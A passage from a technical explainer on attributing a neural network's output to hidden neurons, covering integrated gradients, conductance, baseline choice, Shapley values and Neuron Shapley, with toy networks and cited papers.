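IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

where the gradient inside the integral is the one at the current point on the line. The score is the distance the coordinate travels times its average gradient along the way. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, and the score is 1, as it should be.

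The scores always add up to the total change in output. Coordinate i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′ as α grows, so the chain rule gives

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores, so the two are equal. This equality is called completeness. A ReLU network has kinks where the gradient doesn't exist, but the equality still holds if the path crosses them without running along them.

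### From inputs to a hidden neuron

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, divide each input's score among the neurons of a hidden layer. If the input affects the output only through the layer's activations h₁, h₂, …, then

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

Term j is the part of the input's influence that passes through neuron j. Putting that term into the formula for integrated gradients and summing over all inputs gives the neuron's conductance:

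Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

This form needs the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly, so they limited one experiment to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs is unnecessary. Because xᵢ changes at the rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, the sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ over all inputs is simply the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes along the path. Therefore

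Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ · dhⱼ/dα dα

Conductance multiplies the gradient at the neuron by the small change in the neuron's activation at each step of the path, then adds up the products. Shrikumar and colleagues call this version neuron integrated gradients and compute it as follows.

1. Choose a baseline input x′ and a number of steps n.
2. Run the network on the n + 1 evenly spaced inputs from x′ to x, and record the activation hⱼ(k) at each point k.
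3. At each point after the first, compute the gradient gⱼ(k) of the output with respect to the neuron's activation.
4. Add up gⱼ(k) × [hⱼ(k) − hⱼ(k−1)] over all n steps.

Each backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons at once, so the same n steps score the whole layer.

The proof of completeness is now one line:

Σⱼ Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ Σⱼ ∂F/∂hⱼ · dhⱼ/dα dα = ∫₀¹ dF/dα dα = F(x) − F(x′)

In a transformer, the conductances of one layer's MLP neurons add up to the total only when combined with the part that bypasses the layer through the residual stream. If an early neuron affects the output by activating a neuron in a later layer, both may get credit for the same effect, a problem that *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) points out for a related gradient score. Adding the scores of all neurons in a model can therefore count one effect many times.

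The names of these methods can also mislead. *Neuron Attribution*, part of the documentation for the software library Captum, describes a function, NeuronIntegratedGradients, that explains a neuron's own activation in terms of the inputs. This is not what Shrikumar and colleagues mean by the term. Captum's NeuronConductance function does compute conductance, but it returns one score per input feature, which the user has to add up to get the neuron's total.

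### Saturation, overshoot and wrong signs

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with simpler scores on three tiny networks. Each has one input x, one hidden neuron h and a baseline of x = 0. Since h is the only neuron in its layer, its score should equal the whole change in output from the baseline.

| Network and input | Change in output | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
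|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2x, output min(h, 1), x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h = x, output max(h − 1, 0), x = 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| h = −x, output h, x = 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first network is saturated. The neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2, but the output stops changing once the activation passes 1. The gradient at the end is therefore zero, while conductance adds up gradients of 1 as the activation rises from 0 to 1, for a total of 1. With five steps, the discrete algorithm gives 0.8 because it misses the last part of the output's rise. With 25 steps, it gives 0.96.

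In the second network, the output has only just begun to rise. Gradient times activation assumes that the current slope applied all the way from zero, and so overestimates the neuron's contribution about a hundredfold. Subtracting min(h, 1) from the output would make it get the sign wrong as well, since the output would fall to −0.99 while the estimate stayed at +1.01. (The paper prints max(h, 1) in the first example and an input just below 1 in the second, but with those values neither failure occurs.)

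Internal influence comes from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They average a neuron's gradient over a set of inputs of the researcher's choice. If that set is the straight line from the baseline to the input, the score is

Influenceⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ dα

This leaves out how the neuron's activation changed. In the third network, raising h would raise the output, so the influence is +1, but the activation fell from 0 to −1 and lowered the output. A ReLU neuron's activation can't go below zero, but the same error occurs if the neuron is active on the baseline and inactive on the actual input.

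Internal influence also depends on the scale of the activation. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. This halves the neuron's influence, but its conductance stays the same because the activation changes by twice as much at each step along the path. Influence is still a sensible measure of how strongly the output would respond, on average, to a small increase in activation, but it isn't a share of the output.

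### Other properties, and other methods that preserve the total

Conductance has several properties besides completeness. If the output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, each neuron's conductance is its weight times the change in its activation from the baseline, as expected for a linear network. A neuron that never affects the output gets zero because its gradient is zero everywhere. A neuron whose activation stays the same along the whole path also gets zero, because conductance multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. Conductance therefore misses constant contributions, much as mean ablation does.

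Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, meaning two networks with the same output on every input must give their inputs the same scores. They use this to criticise DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two other methods that satisfy completeness. DeepLIFT, from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, replaces the gradient at each nonlinear function with the total change in the function's output divided by the total change in its input. LRP starts from the output and divides it among the neurons one layer at a time, without changing the total.

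Consider these two networks:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The networks f and g compute the same function, and their output is 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks, because the outer ReLU switches on halfway along the path. DeepLIFT's simplest rule gives the same scores for f but 2 and −1 for g, because the ratios it multiplies differ between the networks. LRP also scores the two networks differently.

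Invariance guarantees less for hidden neurons than for inputs, because networks that compute the same function can have different hidden neurons. For example, replacing a neuron with two identical copies, each with its outgoing weights halved, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but gives each copy half the original conductance. A neuron's conductance therefore depends on how many other neurons compute the same thing.

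The other methods are attractive because they need less computation. In a test by Shrikumar and colleagues on an MNIST classifier, neuron integrated gradients with 100 steps took 1,083 seconds and DeepLIFT took 15, though they say better batching would narrow the gap. Arora and colleagues use RelP, a recent method based on LRP that takes one backward pass. RelP treats each nonlinear operation as a fixed multiplication and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals. Without the halving, gradient times value would credit each factor of a product ab with ab, so the credits would add up to 2ab instead of ab.

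### Is the straight line the only reasonable path?

Any path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness, but different paths can give different scores. For example, if the output is min(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is zero, the straight-line path gives x₁ the full credit of 1 because x₁ is the smaller number along that path. If x₁ rises first and x₂ second, the output stays at zero until x₂ starts to rise, so x₂ gets all the credit.

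Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line by first citing a theorem from economics on dividing a project's costs. According to the theorem, only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity and implementation invariance and also give irrelevant inputs a score of zero. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

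*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a gap in the first step. The economic theorem deals with cost functions, which don't fall as demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall as an input rises. The theorem also deals with paths on which no input reverses direction, and for networks the four properties don't rule out paths on which one does.

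The product F = x₁x₂ shows the problem. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), F is 0 at both ends. One path between them raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, then lowers x₂ back to 0. On this path, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets −1. The scores add up to zero as required, and the method satisfies the other three properties too, but it gives a negative score to x₂, which has the same value in the baseline and the input.

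Adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity fixes this. Under it, no input may get a negative score if the output never falls along any path without backtracking. In the example, the output stays at 0 along the direct path, so the score of −1 violates the axiom. The only methods left are those that use a single path without backtracking or a weighted average over such paths. Shapley values are one such average.

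The second step of the argument also had counterexamples. A different path can follow the straight line whenever two interchangeable inputs have equal values and depart from it otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, rule out such paths by requiring that the scores not depend on units, so that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change them. The straight line is then the only single path without backtracking that meets all the requirements.

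They prove that each of three other sets of axioms singles out integrated gradients. One set concerns products such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, for which integrated gradients divides the output between x₁ and x₂ in proportion to their exponents, 100 to 1, while Shapley values divide it equally. They still doubt that one method is best for every purpose, and note that in cost sharing no method can have all the desirable properties.

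These theorems are about inputs and don't carry over directly to hidden neurons. Every input moves steadily in one direction, but after several layers a neuron's activation can rise and then fall. Suppose a hidden layer has activations h₁ = 4x(1 − x) and h₂ = x, the output is h₁h₂, and x goes from 0 to 1. Neuron 1 starts at 0, peaks at 1 and returns to 0. Its conductance is

∫₀¹ x(4 − 8x) dx = −2/3

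and neuron 2 gets +2/3. The output is 0 at both ends, so the scores are complete. But neuron 1 is silent on the actual input, and setting it to zero there would change nothing. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't claim a uniqueness result for conductance, only that it follows naturally from integrated gradients.

One alternative is to ignore the inputs and move the layer's activations in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. In the example, neuron 1 then stays at 0 throughout and both scores are zero. *Interpretability*, a post from the safety lab Apollo Research, argues for this path. It adds the requirement that if the layer's coordinates are rotated so that one points along the activation vector, that coordinate should get all the credit, because the others are zero. The post sketches a proof that only the straight line through activation space meets this requirement.

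The requirement is more persuasive for the residual stream, which has no preferred coordinates, than for MLP neurons. Another drawback of the straight line is that its intermediate points may be combinations of activations that no input could produce. Conductance uses only combinations that some input produces, even if that input is artificial.

Arora and colleagues use a third version, in which one neuron moves from its baseline activation to its actual one while the rest of the model runs on the actual input. This version isn't complete. In network A, for instance, both neurons score zero, as in single ablation.

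Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons for a narrower purpose. They look for the neurons that contribute to a chosen region of an attribution map, which is a picture of the input with each pixel's score. In the notation of conductance, this means summing only over the inputs in that region R:

Condⱼ(R) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ · Σ_{i in R} (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

If an image classifier relies on an unexpected patch of background, this score indicates which neurons carry the patch's influence. It can find such a neuron even when other parts of the image lower the output through that neuron about as much as the patch raises it, leaving the neuron's total conductance near zero.

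### The choice of baseline

A neuron's score also depends on where the path starts. In the earlier example of a neuron whose activation a stays near 2.5, the logit difference was 2a − 2. On the input where a is 2.6, the neuron's score is 5.2 if its baseline activation is 0, and 0.2 if its baseline activation is 2.5. For conductance, the researcher can't set the baseline activation directly, because the baseline is an input to the whole network and that input determines every neuron's activation.

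Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero, so that the attributions explain the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline's output. The baseline should also contain no signal, because its own features would otherwise affect the attributions. For example, a tiny adversarial change to a picture of a microscope can bring a classifier's "elephant" score to zero, but the picture would still be a poor baseline. The researchers suggest a black image for image models and an all-zero embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) for text models.

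*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) emphasises that every choice of baseline assumes something about what it means for information to be missing. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero because it has the same value in the baseline and the image, even if the black area is the object the classifier recognises. For transformers that classify text, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes baselines made of zeros, mask tokens or padding tokens, and warns that the scores are reliable only if the baseline is appropriate. Language-model researchers often use a counterfactual input instead. Arora and colleagues start from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number when they have one, and from zero activations otherwise.

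Choosing baseline activations separately for each layer can make the layers inconsistent with each other. Apollo Research points out that if one layer is set to its mean activations, the next layer's resulting output will generally differ from its own mean. Zero baselines can be inconsistent in the same way, because a sigmoid neuron doesn't output zero when it receives zero. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline. Running a single baseline input through the whole network, as conductance does, keeps the layers consistent but leaves open which input to use.

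### Artificial inputs and numerical error

Most points on the path are inputs that did not appear in the model's training data. An image model may still handle the midpoint between a black image and a photograph well, because it is a dim photograph. In a language model, the point halfway between a zero embedding and a word's embedding usually doesn't match any word's embedding. The integral weights the gradients there as heavily as those near the real text, although the model's behaviour at such points may have little to do with how it processes language.

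In some language models the extra points don't seem to help. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tests how well several methods identify the input tokens a prediction depends on, using six models and two datasets. Integrated gradients with 20 points did clearly worse than a single gradient times the input in six of the twelve comparisons, about equally well in five, and better in one. These scores were for tokens, not neurons, and the tests zeroed the tokens' embeddings, which is itself artificial.

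Numerical error is a separate problem, and it depends on the number of steps used. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports tests of 100 to 1,500 steps on language models. Falcon, Llama and Mistral models needed about 500. A Qwen model converged more slowly, so the researchers used 1,000 for it. Captum's default is 50 steps.

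Studies of neurons in language models have used far fewer steps. Arora and colleagues used 10, and describe integrated gradients as noisy and computationally intensive in deep models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports a check on Pythia-1B with only 8 steps, in which 44 of the 50 highest-scoring neurons were also in the top 50 under RelP. A small number of steps may be enough here, because a path between two similar sentences is shorter than one from zero, and a rough ranking requires less precision than exact shares.

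Completeness can be used to check the result. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that for input scores, the gap between their sum and F(x) − F(x′) equals the numerical error in the integral of the total. But the check can miss errors in individual scores because they can cancel. In the h₁h₂ example, the discrete algorithm with four steps gives −0.625 and +0.625, which have exactly the right sum even though each is off by 0.042.

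Hidden neurons add a source of error that inputs don't have. An input changes at a constant, known rate along a straight path, but the algorithm has to estimate the change in a neuron's activation from the difference between neighbouring points. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes the same extra error for inputs that move along curved paths, and notes that it vanishes as the steps become smaller.

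Occasionally, no number of steps is enough. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The function has a kink along the whole path, so its gradient doesn't exist anywhere on it. Software will still return attributions, but they depend on how the function is written. If it is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and the software treats the slope of ReLU at zero as 0, x₂ gets all the credit. Writing the same function as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives all the credit to x₁.

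### Is completeness worth wanting?

Commenters on Apollo Research's post briefly debated whether attributions need completeness. One tentatively argued that they don't, and that no sensible method could provide it. They also saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline, whether the baseline is zero or the mean. Another replied, also tentatively, that scores without some such constraint would hardly count as attributions, because completeness normalises them.

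Networks A and B offer some support to both. If both activations move from 0 to 1 in a straight line, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path in A and on the second half in B, so each neuron scores one half in both networks. These scores add up to the output, which the single ablation effects do not. But unlike ablation, they don't distinguish the redundant neurons in A from the neurons in B, which are both needed.

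Completeness doesn't show that the split is right, since dividing the total equally among all neurons would satisfy it without using any information about the network. It matters for claims about shares, such as that ten neurons account for 60% of a logit difference, but is of little use to a researcher who only wants to know which neurons are necessary.

The objection about the baseline is harder to answer. In a saturated network, only the gradients far from the actual input reveal a neuron's contribution, so a method that ignored them would fail in the same way as the plain gradient. But if the model never operates near the baseline, those gradients may describe behaviour that doesn't occur on real inputs. A counterfactual baseline reduces the problem because its starting point is realistic, although the points between it and the input are still artificial.

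Apollo Research combines scores from many inputs by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This does not preserve completeness, as a plain average would, but in a plain average positive and negative scores could cancel and make an important feature look irrelevant.

For one neuron, integrated gradients is slower than ablating to the baseline, since ablation takes a single extra run and integrated gradients takes a forward and a backward pass at every step along the path. For many neurons, integrated gradients is faster. Ablating each of the 11,008 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-7B takes 11,008 runs per input, while 50 steps along the path give the conductance of all of them.

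## How are removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values related?

Ablation moves one neuron from its actual activation to its baseline in one step, while integrated gradients move many numbers at once in small steps. Both measure how the output changes between two states of the network, one with every neuron at its baseline and the other with every neuron at its actual value. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over many routes between these states. Within a layer, the methods differ only in the route they take.

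### Routes from the baseline to the actual activations

Take one layer with activations h₁ to hₙ, and let F(h) be the output when the layer has those activations and the later layers respond as usual. Everything that bypasses the layer keeps its value from the actual input. On any route from the baseline to the actual activations, neuron i's score is

scoreᵢ = ∫ ∂F/∂hᵢ dhᵢ

As with conductance, the scores of all neurons on the same route add up to the total change in output.

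The simplest routes change one neuron at a time. While neuron i changes, the others stay fixed, so neuron i is credited with all of the change in output during that step. Let v(S) be the output when the neurons in the set S have their actual values and the rest are at baseline.

| Score | When neuron i moves | Neuron i's score |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | last | v(all) − v(all except i) |
| Adding alone | first | v(i) − v(none) |
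| Shapley value | in every possible position, averaged over all orders | average of v(S and i) − v(S), where S moved before i |
| Integrated gradients on the layer | together with all the others, in a straight line | distance moved × average gradient |

Removing a neuron measures the effect of moving it last, after all the others. Only one neuron can be last in any given order, so each neuron's removal effect comes from a different order, and these effects need not add up to the total. The scores from any single order do add up to the total, and so does their average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. For n neurons there are n! orders, which is 6 for three neurons and about 3.6 million for ten.

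Integrated gradients follow the diagonal, along which all neurons have covered the same fraction of their distance at every moment. Conductance follows the curve that the activations trace as the input moves. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* describes weighted averages over routes. Integrated gradients put all the weight on the diagonal, while Shapley values divide it equally among the n! orders.

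### Moving one neuron alone

Suppose only neuron i moves, from its baseline b to its actual activation a. The other neurons in the layer keep their actual values, and the later layers respond. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

∫ ∂F/∂hᵢ dhᵢ (from b to a) = F(hᵢ = a) − F(hᵢ = b)

The right side is the fall in output from ablating neuron i to b. The integral of a single neuron's gradient therefore equals its ablation effect exactly, however nonlinear the network is. If F is the loss, the integral is minus the change in loss. The identity holds for every input and every replacement value, so it also holds for averages over them, including mean and resample ablation. Sundararajan and colleagues note the equivalent fact about inputs, that if only one coordinate differs from the baseline, its attribution is the whole difference in output, by completeness.

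A third toy network, network C, shows how attribution changes when both activations rise together. Its output is h₁h₂², again with both activations at 1 and a baseline of 0. If h₁ stays at 1 while h₂ rises from 0 to 1, the gradient with respect to h₂ is 2h₂, which integrates to 1. Removing neuron 2 also lowers the output by 1. If both activations rise together, the gradient with respect to h₂ at a fraction α of the way is 2α², which integrates to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 is attributed to neuron 1.

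Both calculations integrate exact gradients, but their results differ because h₁ is also low during the early part of the joint path. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because the neurons move jointly. Integrating gradients does not in itself make a score more rigorous than ablation.

Integrated gradients scores for a layer's neurons are guaranteed to add up to the effect of setting the whole layer to zero only if all the neurons are scaled together, a condition that is easy to miss in the notation. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues) applies integrated gradients to hidden neurons and states that each layer's scores add up in this way. But its printed formula scales only one neuron's activation from 0 to its actual value. Read literally, the formula gives the effect of ablating that neuron alone, and these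 single-neuron effects need not add up to the effect of zeroing the layer.

### Three networks compared

| Network | Output at (h₁, h₂) | Removal | Adding alone | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | min(h₁ + h₂, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| B | max(h₁ + h₂ − 1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| C | h₁h₂² | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅔ | ½, ½ |

With two neurons, a neuron's Shapley value is the average of the effect of removing it and the effect of adding it alone. This equals the ablation effect plus half the interaction, Δ(i) + I/2, which is 0 + ½ = ½ in network A and 1 − ½ = ½ in network B.

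Networks B and C have the same output for all four combinations of present and absent neurons, so no score computed only from those outputs can distinguish them. Integrated gradients can, because they also use what happens when neurons are partially active. In network C, lowering h₂ by 10% cuts the output by 19%, while lowering h₁ by 10% cuts it by 10%. Giving neuron 2 twice neuron 1's share makes sense if partial activations matter to the researcher, which they probably don't for a neuron that is always either off or fully on.

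Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extend this comparison to any number of inputs. They split the output into independent effects and interactions. For a group R, let c_R be the part of the output that appears only when all members of R are present, after subtracting what smaller groups within R contribute. Then

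- adding alone gives i only its independent effect;
- removal gives i the whole of c_R for every group R it belongs to;
- the Shapley value gives i an equal share, c_R/|R|, where |R| is the number of members;
- integrated gradients divide each term of the interaction in proportion to the exponents, as in network C.

Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room by the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the score is 5. Removal gives the book 5 and the desk and the lamp 2 each, for a total of 9. Shapley values give 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔, which add up to 5. The derivation uses a Taylor expansion, which doesn't exist at the kinks of ReLU networks or of networks A and B. Deng and colleagues suggest using a smooth approximation in such cases.

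They judge removal unfaithful because it counts the same interaction several times. That is a fault when removal is used to divide the output, but not when it is used to test necessity, because taking away the lamp does eliminate the full 2 points.

The comparison doesn't settle how to divide an interaction. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Shapley values give each input half the credit, while integrated gradients credit only x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) suggests integrated gradients when inputs that contribute more should get more credit, and Shapley values when inputs should be treated equally, as neighbouring pixels often should.

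If the output has no interactions, all routes give the same scores. The sets of neurons that Yavuz tested came fairly close to this.

### Shares cannot identify a spare neuron

Like integrated gradients, Shapley values give one half to every neuron in networks A and B, so they don't distinguish the spare neurons in A from the indispensable ones in B. Every complete method that treats identical neurons equally gives the same answer, so the agreement between these two methods isn't independent evidence that one half is right. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues more generally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

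Shapley values also fail to distinguish redundant neurons from jointly necessary ones in larger groups. If any one of ten identical neurons is enough for an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, and removing any one of them changes nothing. If all ten are needed, each still has a value of 0.1, but removing any one eliminates the output. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) illustrates redundancy with an orchestra. Each string player has a small Shapley value because the others cover for a missing one, although the section's combined value can be large. You can't tell from the small value alone that the player is replaceable.

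Shares also don't predict what happens when several parts are missing. In *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) imagine an AI system that recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 units to three test results. A doctor might expect the system to recommend 2 units without the third result, but it could recommend 3.

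They prove that this problem is unavoidable for any explanation simpler than the network. A single explanation that was correct for every combination of features would compute the same function as the network, so it couldn't be simpler. In network A, the best least-squares additive approximation over all four combinations is ¼ + ½p₁ + ½p₂, where p is 1 for a present neuron and 0 for an absent one. It is off by ¼ for every combination. Adding an interaction term gives the exact function, p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, in which the negative term represents the redundancy that the two neurons' shares don't show.

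### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to the filters of image classifiers. They let V(S) be the network's performance, usually accuracy, when only the filters in S work normally. They fix each of the other filters at its mean output over a set of validation images, which is mean ablation, although they describe these filters as "zeroed out". The filters can be in any layer, and those in S still respond to changes in their input caused by ablating earlier filters.

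They require the scores to add up to the network's performance and to satisfy three axioms:

- Zero contribution: a filter that never changes performance, whichever others are present, gets 0.
- Symmetry: two filters that make the same difference to every set of other filters get equal scores.
- Additivity: if performance is the sum of two measures, a filter's score is the sum of its scores on each.

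Only the Shapley value meets all these requirements. The proof starts from a measure that equals 1 if every member of a group R is present and 0 otherwise. Filters outside R never change it, so they get 0. The members of R are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1, so each gets 1/|R|. Any performance measure is a weighted sum of such measures, with the interaction parts c_R as weights. By additivity, filter i's score is therefore the sum of c_R/|R| over all groups R that contain it. Deng and colleagues derive the same formula.

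Calculating Shapley values exactly for the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, would require evaluating every subset of those filters. Ghorbani and Zou make estimating the values feasible in three ways.

1. Permutation sampling. They start with the intact network and remove filters one by one in random order. Each drop in accuracy is one sample of the removed filter's contribution, and the average over many orders estimates its score.
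2. Truncation. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, they stop and assign 0 to all the filters that remain. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3, so this skips more than 90% of the runs.
3. A bandit algorithm, named after the problem of finding the best slot machine in few plays. It keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each filter's score and takes new samples only for filters that might or might not belong in the top 100. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this cut the number of samples by a factor of about 11, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

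Truncation also shows that these scores can detect little redundancy. A filter's score comes almost entirely from orders in which over 90% of the network is still intact when the filter is removed. On average, a given backup filter is already missing in only about 5% of those orders, compared with half of the orders in network A. In a network this fragile, the Shapley value is much closer to plain removal than one would expect from the general formula.

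Nevertheless, removing the 10 highest-scoring filters lowered the test accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also compared the ranking with conductance on four tasks.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to bring Inception-v3 down to chance | 30 | about 60 |
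| Accuracy on carousels after removing 10 and 20 filters | 20%, 8% | 64%, 40% |
| Normal accuracy after removing the filters that an attack exploits | 67% (16 filters) | 53.2% (20 filters) |
| Accuracy of a face classifier after removing its most harmful filters | 91.7% | 88.7% (105 filters) |

In the third test, an attacker changes images slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Removing the 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, though Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack. In the fourth test, SqueezeNet classified gender from photographs with 84.9% accuracy on a balanced set of faces but 54.7% on Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women to 81.9%.

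These comparisons favour Neuron Shapley for reasons other than its averaging over orders. Its scores measure the same thing as the test, performance with filters fixed at their means, while conductance measures each filter's contribution to individual predictions relative to a baseline image. In the comparison on overall accuracy, Neuron Shapley also used 25,000 images and conductance used 100.

Single removal is a fairer comparison because it can use the same measure as Neuron Shapley. In tests on four classes, the filters Neuron Shapley picked also did more damage when removed than those picked by single removal, weight size or activation size. But the tests scored filters on only 25 images per class, so accuracy could change only in steps of 4 percentage points. Most single removals would probably have changed no answers, leaving thousands of filters tied at 0. Permutation sampling breaks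 such ties by testing each filter many times with other filters already removed. Part of Neuron Shapley's advantage may therefore come from more informative measurements rather than from the fairness of the Shapley value. Measuring the effects of single removals with a continuous loss would test this.

Ghorbani and Zou report that Neuron Shapley and conductance took similar amounts of computing time, 21 and 19 hours respectively on 100 machines. However, they calculated conductance separately for each filter. The faster form by Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje scores all filters at once, so 50 steps on each of 100 images would take 5,000 forward and backward passes instead of the roughly 46 million that Ghorbani and Zou report.

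Redundancy also affected the scores of a second SqueezeNet, trained with dropout on half the filters at a time. Its scores were closer to zero than the first network's, and removing its top filters did less damage, but removing 30 of them still destroyed its performance.

Later work extends the approach beyond a single performance number. Fakhar and colleagues calculated each unit's Shapley value for the output of a small recurrent network at every time step. One unit whose activity barely fluctuated contributed a great deal, so activity was a poor guide to contribution. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to image generators and to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model built from many expert subnetworks, and reports experts specific to particular languages. Each expert contains many neurons, so this result is only weak evidence about single neurons.

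### The axioms do not choose the game

The Shapley value is unique only after a researcher has chosen the participants, what counts as a participant being absent, and how to measure performance. Suppose a network adds two activations, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, with a baseline of 0.

| What the researcher measures | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| The output itself | 2, 1 |
| Whether the output exceeds 0.5 | ½, ½ |
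| Whether the output exceeds 1.5 | 1, 0 |
| Whether the output exceeds 2.5 | ½, ½ |

All four rows satisfy every axiom. When a researcher uses accuracy, the shares depend on how far each input lies from the decision threshold, as in the last three rows.

The choice of participants matters just as much. Khakzar and colleagues define a neuron's Shapley value using only neurons in the same layer. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel, each in a different layer. A layer-by-layer calculation would never remove two of them together, so it would miss their redundancy. Ghorbani and Zou criticise layer-by-layer scores for this reason.

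SHAP, the popular software that applies Shapley values to a model's inputs, involves a similar choice about how to define a missing input. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common definitions. One averages over the values the missing input takes in the data as a whole, which corresponds to resample ablation. The other averages only over values that occur together with the inputs still present. If the two neurons in network B always had equal activations, the second definition would fill in the missing activation from the other neuron, so removing either one would appear to have no effect, as in network A.

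Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. *The Explanation Game* (2025) criticises the game that SHAP uses, while *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* keeps Shapley values and redefines the game to avoid the known bad cases. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) question whether the axioms are relevant to attribution and look at other ways of dividing the total.

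### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what we can infer from complete scores. Their theorem covers every complete method that also satisfies a weak form of linearity, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these conditions.

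Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes slightly, for example whether it rises or falls. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside this small range, and that the model could be any function from a rich class that includes piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do. Under those conditions, no test based only on the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing:

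specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the test detects the target behaviour, and specificity is how often it correctly identifies the alternative, both in the worst case over possible models. A coin toss already reaches the limit, with 0.5 for each.

The proof constructs models that get the same score, however differently they behave near the actual input. Three functions of a single activation h, whose actual value is 1 and baseline is 0, illustrate this.

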